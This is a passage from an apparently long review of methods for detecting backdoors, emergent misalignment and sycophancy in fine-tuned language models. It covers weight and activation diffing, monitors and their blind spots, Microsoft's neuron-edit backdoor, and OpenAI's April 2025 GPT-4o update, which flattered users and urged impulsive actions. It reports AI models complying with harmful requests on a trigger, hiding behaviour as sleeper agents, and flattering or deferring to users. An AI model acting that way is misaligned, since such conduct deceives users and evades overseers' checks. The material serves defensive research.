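so tokens that match the strongest input patterns v are the ones that fine-tuning taught the matrix to respond to. They ran every token in the vocabulary through the suspect model and ranked the tokens by how closely they matched those patterns in the first eight layers. The made-up trigger word came first in both harmful-compliance models. A word for Musk came first in his model, and a composer's name came second in the classical-music model. For the fixed reply and the string-triggered whales, the payload crowded out the trigger, and "hate" and "whale" topped the lists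 instead.

Then they ran the same search on the controls. The made-up word again came first in both, and words for Musk and classical music came second and third. The search finds any distinctive word the model has learned from the training prompts, whether or not it is a trigger. A tester would still have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Even so, a shortlist of that quality would be valuable. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried the first step of Microsoft's trigger scanner, which samples text the model has memorised. With 2,000 samples per model, the trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th. Their test was rougher than the scanner's own, because they counted single tokens instead of looking for recurring strings. Still, the result suggests memorised text does not always reveal the trigger.

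### How the original tests differed

In its original form, Watch the Weights never translates directions into words. It monitors a model in use. For every token that the model processes, it measures how closely the activations a line up with each direction u:

cos(a, u) = (a · u) / (‖a‖ ‖u‖)

The method records the highest and lowest values seen for each direction on normal traffic, and flags any input whose value falls outside that range. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, using two public collections of conversations as normal traffic.

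| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered answers flagged | Normal conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, five kinds of trigger | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 56–99% | about 1% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |

On the five models trained with poisoned feedback, the method flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts, with a false positive rate of at most 2%. BEAT, a black-box detector, flagged between 0% and 17% of them at the same false positive limit. The method's rates are good for one that is given no examples of the backdoor.

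The weakest LoRA result, 67%, came from a model with several triggers, including the words "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan believe that these words were common in the normal traffic, so each appearance would have widened the range that counted as normal. The result was much better with other trigger words.

The false positive rate also depends on how much traffic the monitor has seen. If inputs arrive in random order, the latest of n inputs has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. The monitor uses 40 directions per layer, so a model with 32 layers has 1,280, and this bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The real rate can be much lower, because an unusual input often sets new extremes in many directions at once.

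Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 whole models, none of which had a trigger. These were narrow fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. Six had learned to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice or promote extreme sports, and had become emergently misaligned as a result. Six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences.

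An auditing agent built on GPT-5 received the translated words, along with answers that the fine-tuned model wrote while the researchers added a multiple of δ to its activations. Adding δ pushes the model towards its training material. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the cat-loving model offered a "cozy cat coffee". The agent could also send five prompts to both models. It then described the purpose of the fine-tuning, and another model graded the description from 1 to 5.

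The agent identified the general objective, earning a grade of 2 or more, for 91% of the models. An agent without ADL did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. A grade of 4 or more required specific details, and the agent earned it for 30% of the models with ADL and 1% without. ADL clearly helps, but the 91% overstates the agent's success, because for the misaligned models it could earn a 2 by recognising either that the training was about medicine or that the advice was bad. All 33 models had a narrow objective to find, so the test could not measure a false positive rate.

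ADL's 91% and the monitor's 56% to 100% therefore can't be used to rank the two methods. The 91% is the share of models whose training an agent could roughly describe, and the 56% to 100% is the share of triggered answers that set off an alarm. Watch the Weights can catch a backdoor whose trigger the tester never guessed, but only once somebody uses that trigger. ADL can be applied before anyone uses the model, though it needs the fine-tuning to have detectably changed how the model processes ordinary text.

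### What unrelated training data does to the traces

Minder and colleagues suspected that such a clear mark was a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by thinking of cakes all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tune's activations that lies along δ with the base model's:

h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, with P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

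All three models tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, while two became better at predicting ordinary text. The third had drifted so far from its base that swapping in the base's activations along almost any direction did some harm. So the constant shift helped with the training data and mostly hurt elsewhere, as overfitting would.

The researchers then kept 40,000 documents of false facts and mixed in ordinary text. Adding just 4,000 ordinary texts reduced the traces considerably. With 40,000, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 in any setting, and with 80,000, adding δ barely moved the model's answers towards the training documents. In one small Llama model, the traces vanished with just 4,000, although that model also learned the false facts less well. The experiment used only models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, but the direction of the effect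 was consistent.

When Kocher and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data, Diff Mining found more relevant words than ADL at every ratio. An agent that saw those words also described the fine-tuning better. ADL averages everything into a few directions, so a weak signal is lost, whereas Diff Mining can still count a token whose logit rises slightly but often. On models with many implanted biases, a single pass of Diff Mining found words related to only about a third of the biases, though that would still give an auditor a good start.

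A tester doesn't need exactly the right base model. Minder and colleagues compared ten fine-tuned chat models with the raw models from before chat training, so the differences included the effects of all the chat training as well. The agent still did about as well as it had with the exact base models. The narrow training evidently left a much stronger mark than the chat training. Broad chat training on its own left little or no trace that ADL could detect.

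### Concentrated and broad weight changes

Microsoft researchers showed that someone with access to a model's stored weights could plant a backdoor without fine-tuning, by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. They named the technique Lazarus. In November 2026, Microsoft advised comparing each saved copy of a model with its supposed base model before deployment and whenever the model is updated, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. An edit of this kind changes a few weight vectors a great deal, whereas ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes across many weights.

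The difference between an edit to a few neurons and a change spread across many should be easy to measure. In a matrix with 10,000 columns, one per neuron, the ten columns that changed most would account for 0.1% of the total squared change if fine-tuning had changed every column equally, and all of it if someone had edited only ten neurons. *SilentCall*'s audit instead measured how far a model's weights had shifted overall, and an edit to ten neurons might barely affect that measure.

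A broad change can still be unsafe. Petrowitsch's fully fine-tuned backdoors came from ordinary training, which can change every column of a matrix. A LoRA fine-tune changes a matrix in only a few directions, but each direction can involve thousands of neurons, so the change also looks broad when counted by column. Microsoft's check suits models that someone may have edited in storage, but a model that has drifted through fine-tuning would pass it.

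Microsoft also suggests having advanced AI agents inspect the weights. Its researchers say that these agents can spot the edits, but that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe. Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, objected that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false positive rates or costs. The advice is a sensible precaution, but without those figures nobody outside the company can judge how well it works.

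### No test on a diffuse shift towards overobedience

No published test appears to show whether Watch the Weights, ADL or Diff Mining can detect a diffuse shift towards overobedience. Models with harmful-compliance backdoors show this behaviour only when triggered, and Minder's misaligned models, which need no trigger, each learned from a single narrow subject.

The closest study is *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which tested two other diffing methods on the 56 models of AuditBench, whose 14 implanted behaviours include flattery. One method keeps only the largest singular component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, of each weight difference. The other amplifies the difference in logits while the model generates text, and it works without the base model if the tester substitutes a reference model with a safety prompt. The weight method improved greatly on earlier methods for models trained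 on synthetic documents, but hardly beat the baseline for models trained on example conversations. The main results group the models by how they were trained, so they don't show how well either method finds flattery. A deliberately implanted behaviour is also probably easier to find than a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

Overobedience will probably be hard to detect this way. No single word marks it, so Petrowitsch and colleagues had to use refusal words even for an extreme case of compliance. Their weight method also does not show whether a model has learned to refuse more or less. The parts of ΔW have no natural sign, since reversing both u and v leaves the product unchanged, so the method reads each direction with both signs. "Sorry" and "cannot" could therefore top the list in either case. The harmless control, which was trained to refuse, also had those words near the top.

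Monitoring with Watch the Weights has a different weakness. It learns its normal range from the fine-tuned model's own traffic, so if the model defers to users in most conversations, the monitor treats deference as normal and doesn't flag it. Activation-matched fine-tuning, a newer technique, has a similar weakness. It trains a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. A backdoor should show up as a difference because ordinary prompts never trigger it. But the reference model would learn to reproduce a general change in behaviour, so the comparison would miss it.

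ADL and Diff Mining look for changes on ordinary text, which is where drift occurs. How well they detect drift may depend on the data that caused it. The obedient-agent examples of Qi and colleagues all share one theme, and such data leaves a readable trace, although ten examples may be too few to leave much of one. The Alpaca dataset, which also weakened refusals, covers many subjects and is closer to the broad chat training in which ADL found almost nothing.

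A tester who already suspects overobedience would measure it directly by running the same requests through the fine-tuned model, its base model and a benign control. The tester might also measure it with a direction for that one trait, like those researchers track during training. A tester with such a specific suspicion doesn't need a method that can discover any kind of change.

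## Tracking misalignment as it grows during fine-tuning

A developer can check for drift while fine-tuning is still under way. Training software can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every few steps, and the developer can compare each checkpoint with the model as it was before fine-tuning. If the comparison shows drift, the developer can stop training early.

### Turning a trait into a direction

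*Persona vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method for tracking misalignment during fine-tuning. To get a vector for "evil", the researchers have a model answer the same questions under instructions to be malicious and again under instructions to be helpful. They then subtract the average activations for the helpful answers from the average for the malicious ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction to separate deference from flattery.

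Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, track seven traits at once: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting human correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and paired every prompt with the same 30 questions. That gives 150 sets of activations on each side. They read the activations at the last token of the input, before the model has written any answer, and compute

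d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖

where h̄⁺ and h̄⁻ are the two averages. The directions come from the original model and stay fixed throughout training. At each checkpoint k, the researchers run 115 neutral prompts, average the activations to get h̄_k, and measure how far the model has moved along each direction:

Δs_k = (h̄_k − h̄₀) · d / ‖h̄₀‖

Here h̄₀ is the average for the original model. Dividing by its length makes models with large and small activations comparable.

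Suppose each activation has only two numbers. They average (3, 1) under the harmless prompts and (1, 1) under the harmful ones, so d is (1, 0). If fine-tuning moves the average on neutral prompts from (3, 4) to (2, 6), the harmlessness score changes by −1/5. The second number changed more than the first, but it doesn't affect the score because its average is the same under the harmless and harmful prompts.

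### Setting the alarm

Nghiem and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a model's behaviour from the seven scores, because a developer can't tell from a score of −0.2 how the model will behave. They fine-tuned four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) with LoRA, using 1,000 examples per run and 13 checkpoints. At each checkpoint the model also answered 72 open questions from Betley's group, and GPT-4o graded the usable answers to give a misalignment rate. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if its rate is above 6%, a threshold the researchers chose using only the calibration data.

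The researchers used four datasets for calibration: insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics problems, and a mostly harmless mixture in which the model sometimes complied with harmful requests. For each of the four models, they trained a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) to predict the misalignment rate from the seven scores. The alarm sounds when the predicted rate is above 6%. They then tested the alarm on three other datasets: number sequences with sinister associations, risky financial advice, and subtly wrong medical, legal and security advice.

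The checkpoint labels are rough. If all 72 answers are usable, a checkpoint with four misaligned answers (5.6%) is labeled safe and one with five (6.9%) is labeled dangerous, though chance alone would typically move the count by about two. Mistral was labeled dangerous at nine checkpoints during fine-tuning on school mathematics. The choice of judge matters less, since Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o gave the same labels to all 36 final test checkpoints when grading the same answers.

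### How well it detects emergent misalignment

The test covered 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. The table compares the seven-trait alarm with alarms built on other measurements.

| What the alarm uses | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait scores | 98.2% | 2.0% |
| "Evil" persona vector | 96.3% | 25.5% |
| Movement along the main direction of drift | 81.1% | 4.8% |
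| Size of the change in activations | 76.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 53.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits matters. Seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality detected only 63% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions did worse. But part of the seven-trait alarm's advantage comes from the random forest. With a simple linear formula instead, the alarm detected 83.4% with a false positive rate of 21.1%, which is not clearly better than the evil vector.

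In the test data, all 24 runs on bad advice became dangerous and all 12 runs on number sequences stayed safe, so an alarm that merely recognised advice would also have scored well. As a better control, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on reckless stories about extreme sports and, separately, on safety-conscious stories written for the same prompts. The safe stories also moved the activations, in Llama 72% as far as the reckless ones did. Without refitting, the alarm detected 93.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. It therefore responds to harmful content and not just to fine-tuning, although it missed half of the dangerous checkpoints in Qwen, whose misalignment was mild.

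The activation-based alarm gives little advance notice. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, 16 set it off at the same checkpoint where the measured misalignment rate crossed 6%, four set it off earlier and four later. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. The alarm's main benefit is that reading activations on 115 prompts costs much less than generating answers and paying another model to grade them. A developer could check the alarm at every checkpoint and run the full behavioural test only when it sounds.

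### Where the alarm fails

The alarm needs examples of dangerous checkpoints in its calibration data. When Nghiem and colleagues left bad medical advice out of that data and tested on it, the alarm missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. A random forest averages the rates in its training data, so it cannot predict a dangerous rate if those rates were all safe. This also makes the headline result less impressive, since the alarm had trained on bad medical advice and one of the test sets contained more of it.

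An alarm calibrated on the four smaller models worked unevenly on larger ones. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it caught every dangerous checkpoint, with a false positive rate of 7.4%. In Qwen 2.5 14B, it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints. Calibrating it on that model's own runs reduced the misses to nine, with no false positives.

Other changes in training also made the threshold less reliable. Under full fine-tuning, the activations moved as far in ten steps as in about 60 steps with LoRA, and the alarm missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. In much longer runs on Alpaca, an alarm based only on movement along the main direction of drift flagged about 69% of checkpoints, though the model's misalignment rate never passed 6%. Accounting for the number of training steps nearly eliminated these false alarms.

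The alarm's most serious failure was on models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning began. It never went off for these models because it measures change from the starting point, and recalibration did not make it reliable. A downloaded model may already be misaligned in this way when someone starts fine-tuning it. The alarm also cannot be relied on to detect planted backdoors, because its 115 neutral prompts would not contain the trigger.

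### Small doses of bad data

If activations and behaviour cross the threshold for misalignment together, as they mostly did in those tests, measuring activations is a quicker substitute for a behavioural test. One exploratory experiment suggests that activations can do more than replace such a test. An independent experimenter fine-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on medical advice, of which 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100% was bad. The experimenter then measured the cosine distance, 1 − cos(a, b), between each model's activations, a, and those of a model trained only on good advice, b, on the same prompts.

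When 5% of the advice was bad, the distance was already 28% of what it was when all the advice was bad, and at 10% it was 45%. Language models acting as judges flagged a meaningful share of answers to a set of 400 open questions only when all the advice was bad. The experimenter then had an AI agent search for more revealing questions. With the improved set, the judges began to detect misalignment when 50% of the advice was bad, but no questions worked below that level.

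Some of this gap comes from how the two were scored. Any movement counts toward the distance, whereas the search for better questions counted a change only if two judges both scored an answer at least 10 points out of 100 below the good-advice model's. A distance also cannot be negative, and two good-advice models trained with different random seeds would presumably have different activations. A second good-advice model would show how much of the 28% is ordinary variation. Even a real movement might reflect unusual medical text rather than a harmful tendency, because the distance measures movement in any direction, not specifically a harmful one.

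Still, the result deserves a proper replication, because other evidence suggests that ordinary questions miss misalignment from low doses. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on mixtures of insecure code and good conversation looked almost entirely aligned until a question resembled the code. The Llama models may have had the same conditional misalignment. If so, the activations would have revealed real misalignment that the questions missed.

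### Does internal change track misalignment?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are sceptical in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also ran the cycle in the opposite order. At intervals, they asked the model each of Betley's eight questions 50 times. They also looked for sharp turns in the path of the adapter's weights, because Edward Turner and colleagues had reported such a turn around the onset of emergent misalignment.

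If v_t stands for the weights in one of the adapter's matrices at step t, their measure is

c_t = cosine of the angle between (v_{t−5} − v_t) and (v_{t+5} − v_t)

The measure is −1 when the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 when they have reversed direction. Rao and colleagues found a spike near step 200 in the first phase, but it didn't match the change in the model's answers. In later phases the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

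This is good evidence against using sharp turns as a warning. It is consistent with the results on trait directions, because the two methods measure different things. Suppose a model has two weights, and the first controls misalignment while the second does nothing harmful. Over three measurements they go from (0, 0) to (1, 3) to (2, 0), so the first weight rises steadily. The differences from the middle measurement to the other two are (−1, −3) and (1, −3). The cosine between them, c_t, is 0.8, which is close to the value of 1 for a complete reversal. If the second weight had stayed at 0, c_t would have been −1 for the same growth in misalignment.

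The measure also cannot distinguish a model that starts to recover from one that starts to go wrong, because both can produce a value near +1. A trait score has a sign and a fixed reference direction, so it can show steady movement while the weights move back and forth in other directions, which means both findings can be right.

Their results agree that the amount of internal change is a poor guide to danger. The harmless sports stories and the long Alpaca runs both moved activations substantially. This objection applies more to the dose-response experiment than to the seven-trait alarm, because the experiment measured a plain distance.

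It is unclear how a trait monitor would perform in Rao and colleagues' setting, where harmful and harmless training alternate. Nghiem and colleagues tracked models changing in only one direction, and their alarm failed on models that started out misaligned, which suggests that a monitor might do poorly when training alternates.

Rao and colleagues also found that a benign control can mislead when its answers differ in length from the harmful ones. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the misaligned model, and later training on risky advice barely affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. A control should therefore match the harmful data in length and style as well as subject, or the comparison may reflect a difference other than harmfulness.

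### What one behavioural score misses

The usual behavioural test is crude, although everything so far treats it as the truth that internal measurements should predict. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) propose replacing it with EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately: toxic content, hostility to humans, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each behaviour. They applied it to eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets and found that models with nearly the same rate on Betley's eight questions could have very different results across the eight behaviours.

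If an average weights eight behaviours equally and sycophancy rises from 10% to 50% while the rest stay the same, the average rises by only five points. If another behaviour falls by 40 points at the same time, the average doesn't change.

EMERGE compares each fine-tuned model with its base model on identical items and excludes items from the training domain, so that a model trained on insecure code is not marked down for writing malware. Twelve of the 13 datasets also have a benign control, a model trained on the same prompts with good answers. These controls showed almost no rise in misalignment, so the test prompts are not producing the effect. However, Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so small differences between two profiles may be noise.

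A refusal is a good response to a request for a weapon, so EMERGE keeps it in the total. For sycophancy, EMERGE leaves refusals out because a refusal doesn't show whether the model would agree with a false claim. If a model gives 400 coherent responses, of which 100 are refusals and 30 are sycophantic, its sycophancy rate is 30/300, or 10%, rather than 30/400, or 7.5%.

The timing of the test also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein tracked the seven training runs in which their open models became emergently misaligned. At the last checkpoint before the misalignment became statistically significant, the models had learned an average of 93% of their task, writing insecure code, though one Qwen3-235B run had learned only 75%. That checkpoint came as early as step 8 of 40 in DeepSeek-V3.1 and as late as step 36 in its base version.

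A developer can use this gap by stopping training early, which kept at least 90% of the task performance in five of the seven runs. OpenAI does not give customers comparable access to GPT-4o's checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered the learning rate to 3% of its usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. The gap also means that a developer who tests once, finds nothing wrong, and continues training can miss misalignment that develops later.

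"Before misalignment appears" means before a test on 720 sentence completions could detect it, so smaller changes may have started sooner. The order also depends on the data. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B every two steps in *Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop presentation with the same title as the paper from Betley's group. When they trained the model on flawed medical answers, malicious responses began after 3–4% of training. Fabricated facts increased earlier, and Park and colleagues propose using them as a warning 18 to 22 checkpoints ahead.

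That lead of 18 cannot refer to the onset of malicious answers, because they began at steps 14 to 16, the seventh or eighth checkpoint. The warning would also give false alarms. In models trained on flawed mathematics, the fabrication score rose above 60 out of 100 while the malice score stayed below 1. Fabrication is close to what flawed answers teach directly, so its early rise may just be the model learning its task.

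### Asking the model about itself

A small student project tried to track misalignment without access to activations, on the idea that a model's descriptions of itself might change before its behaviour did. The student fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on secure code, on mixtures containing up to 50% insecure code, and on data meant to produce a sleeper agent that writes insecure code but describes itself in reassuring terms. Each model then answered questions such as what kind of AI it was, and faced six rounds of challenges to its answer.

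Some measures looked promising. An index of confident wording rose by 0.54 in the model trained on 50% insecure code and by 0.19 in the secure-code control. GPT-4o also rated how evasive the answers were, on a scale out of 100. The sleeper agent scored 17.5 in the first round, below the control's 20.1, but 38.1 in the fifth.

The experiment can't show an early warning, though, because the behaviour it was meant to predict showed little consistent change. On a test of harmful code, where higher scores mean more harmful, the secure-code control scored 72.8, the model with 25% insecure code scored 65.4 and the one with 50% scored 84.5. The sleeper agent scored 70.9, slightly below the control. The sleeper agent's odd self-descriptions are unsurprising, since its training included answers about itself. Over the rounds of challenges, the index of confident wording changed more in the control than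 in the model with 50% insecure code. Four test questions and one small model are also too little evidence to settle whether self-reports help.

### Overobedience is a different target

Nearly all of this evidence concerns emergent misalignment, so the detection rates cannot be assumed to apply to overobedience. An alarm learns to predict whatever its labels measure, which here is harmful answers to mostly harmless questions. Rao and colleagues also tested their misaligned models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and saw no strong effect, so a model with emergent misalignment need not be overobedient.

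The Alpaca runs show the opposite risk. They were safe throughout by Nghiem and colleagues' definition, so a good alarm for emergent misalignment should not go off. Yet Qi and colleagues found that training on Alpaca made older models comply with many more harmful requests, which a developer could miss by taking the lack of an alarm as proof that the model is safe in general.

Sycophancy was one of the seven traits, but it contributed almost nothing to the alarm. It ranked among the three least useful traits in every model, and a version of the alarm that used only honesty still caught 97% of dangerous checkpoints. The sycophancy direction may still measure sycophancy, even though it adds little to predicting emergent misalignment. But a rise in the sycophancy score is not enough to conclude that a model has become more deferential, because the seven directions overlap, and those for sycophancy,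 power-seeking and confidence tend to point the same way.

The persona-vector work is more encouraging. Chen and colleagues studied sycophancy as one of their three main traits, along with evil and hallucination. Fine-tuned models whose activations had moved further along the sycophancy vector also gave more sycophantic answers, and an alarm for sycophancy would need that relationship. But they measured it after fine-tuning was complete, in many cases on data designed to bring out a particular trait, and a mild, accidental rise would be harder to detect.

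A developer could build such an alarm with the same method by replacing the misalignment rate with separate rates for harmful compliance, deference to errors and flattery, and calibrating against those. EMERGE's items on sycophancy and dangerous content would help measure harmful compliance and deference to errors. The labels would be expensive. Reliably detecting a fall in refusals from 98% to 95% takes about 585 prompts per model, compared with the 72 questions used here. Nghiem and colleagues needed 624 calibration checkpoints, and using 585 prompts for each would mean labelling about 365,000 answers.

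Early stopping relies on the model learning its task before the unwanted behaviour appears, so it may help less here than with emergent misalignment. In Qi and colleagues' obedient-agent examples, the task itself was to be obedient. A company that fine-tunes a model to please its customers could face a milder version of this problem if the model becomes too agreeable as it learns its task.

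## GPT-4o's overly agreeable update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had become too agreeable during training. It reached hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. Most of the outside evidence comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

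The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI does not mention a rise in compliance with plainly harmful requests in either of its accounts, so the known faults are flattery and deference.

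### A change in the balance of rewards

OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

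A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' votes give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the total reward is

R = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user votes

then at w = 0.2 the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At w = 0.4 the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Nobody has to add a bad example to the training data, and neither signal has to change.

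OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and did not publish the model's weights or a test that removed one change at a time. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave the same explanation, but they worked for OpenAI, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. But none of the offline evaluations in the release process tracked sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new model with those of other users, people seemed to like the update.

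The only warning before release came from staff who spent time talking to the model, and accounts differ on how clear it was. OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users with over-the-top language, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. These accounts could both be accurate if the concern never reached the formal review. In both, OpenAI gave user metrics more weight than the staff's concerns.

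The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers, though he had the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI has not said how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine, and without that false positive rate nobody can judge how much weight their doubts deserved. A sycophancy test would have given the testers firmer evidence, and Anthropic had already developed one in 2022.

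A larger A/B test would not have helped. OpenAI was measuring thumbs-up votes, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, and a larger test would only have made those measurements more precise. If people like agreeable answers, all three improve as the model becomes more overly agreeable. The update had also been trained on users' votes, so a good result from users partly confirmed that the training had worked.

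*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live study in which sycophantic replies raised participants' ratings of response quality by 0.38 points and their wish to use the model again by 0.51. Participants also became more convinced that they were in the right, by 1.06 points, and less willing to repair the relationship at issue. A company that looked only at quality ratings and the wish to use the model again would have concluded that the sycophantic model was better. Similarly, four OpenAI employees told the Times that people who had the April update in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily.

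Yet users reported the problem once the model was public. A/B tests average over everyone, and most people see only their own conversations. When a few annoyed users post examples, others can recognise the pattern in their own chats. Complaints that describe a fault are therefore useful evidence, even when average approval is misleading.

### Drift from a baseline that had already moved

The update's sycophancy was drift rather than a backdoor, since it appeared in ordinary conversations. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but it did not depend on memory. OpenAI could have directly compared how the new and previous versions responded to foolish plans and false claims, because it had the weights, the training data and the previous version, which is better access than almost any outside auditor gets.

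Even that comparison might have understated the problem. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which would include the March one. OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. A developer who compares each update only with the one before can miss drift that builds up over several updates, so it makes sense to keep an older version as a fixed reference.

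Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases can't simply be attributed to the April update, which was public for only a few days.

The incident shows that a large shift can pass a major developer's whole release process, but it is little evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If exactly one was faulty and the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of faulty updates would be about 0.5% to 72%. The count of one is also doubtful, given what Altman said about March. People know about the April update because its flattery was blatant enough to mock. A shift half as large would have passed the same tests and might never have drawn a complaint.

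### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. In its first account, it had said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose among several personalities.

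Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included the missing measurement of sycophancy. OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of messages that could elicit sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

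The fast model's offline score fell by 64%, so the two kinds of test gave fairly similar results. This A/B test was better than April's because it measured sycophancy instead of users' approval. Still, OpenAI gave no absolute rate for real traffic, and a model trained against a sycophancy score can be expected to do well on similar scores. The comparison was with the version of GPT-4o then in use, not with the withdrawn update.

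Later reporting on sycophancy is thinner. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August 2026 system card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on it. The closest measure is emotional reliance, for which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* introduced a test set in October 2025. In simulated conversations with difficult users, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses met the policy on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI did not count this difference as significant. The share of responses that met the policy on self-harm fell significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI saw no such rise in bad responses in its online tests, so it released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. A high score on emotional reliance would not show that a model corrects users' mistakes, so these results don't establish whether sycophancy has kept falling.

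The commercial pressure remains. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with people, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. However, training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026).

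### How much depends on the test

Outside researchers have tested many newer models, but their results depend heavily on how they ask. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, to 106 models. Each model had to answer yes or no, and Parikh measured

tag effect = P(yes | "Willow is the better choice, right?") − P(yes | "Is Willow the better choice?")

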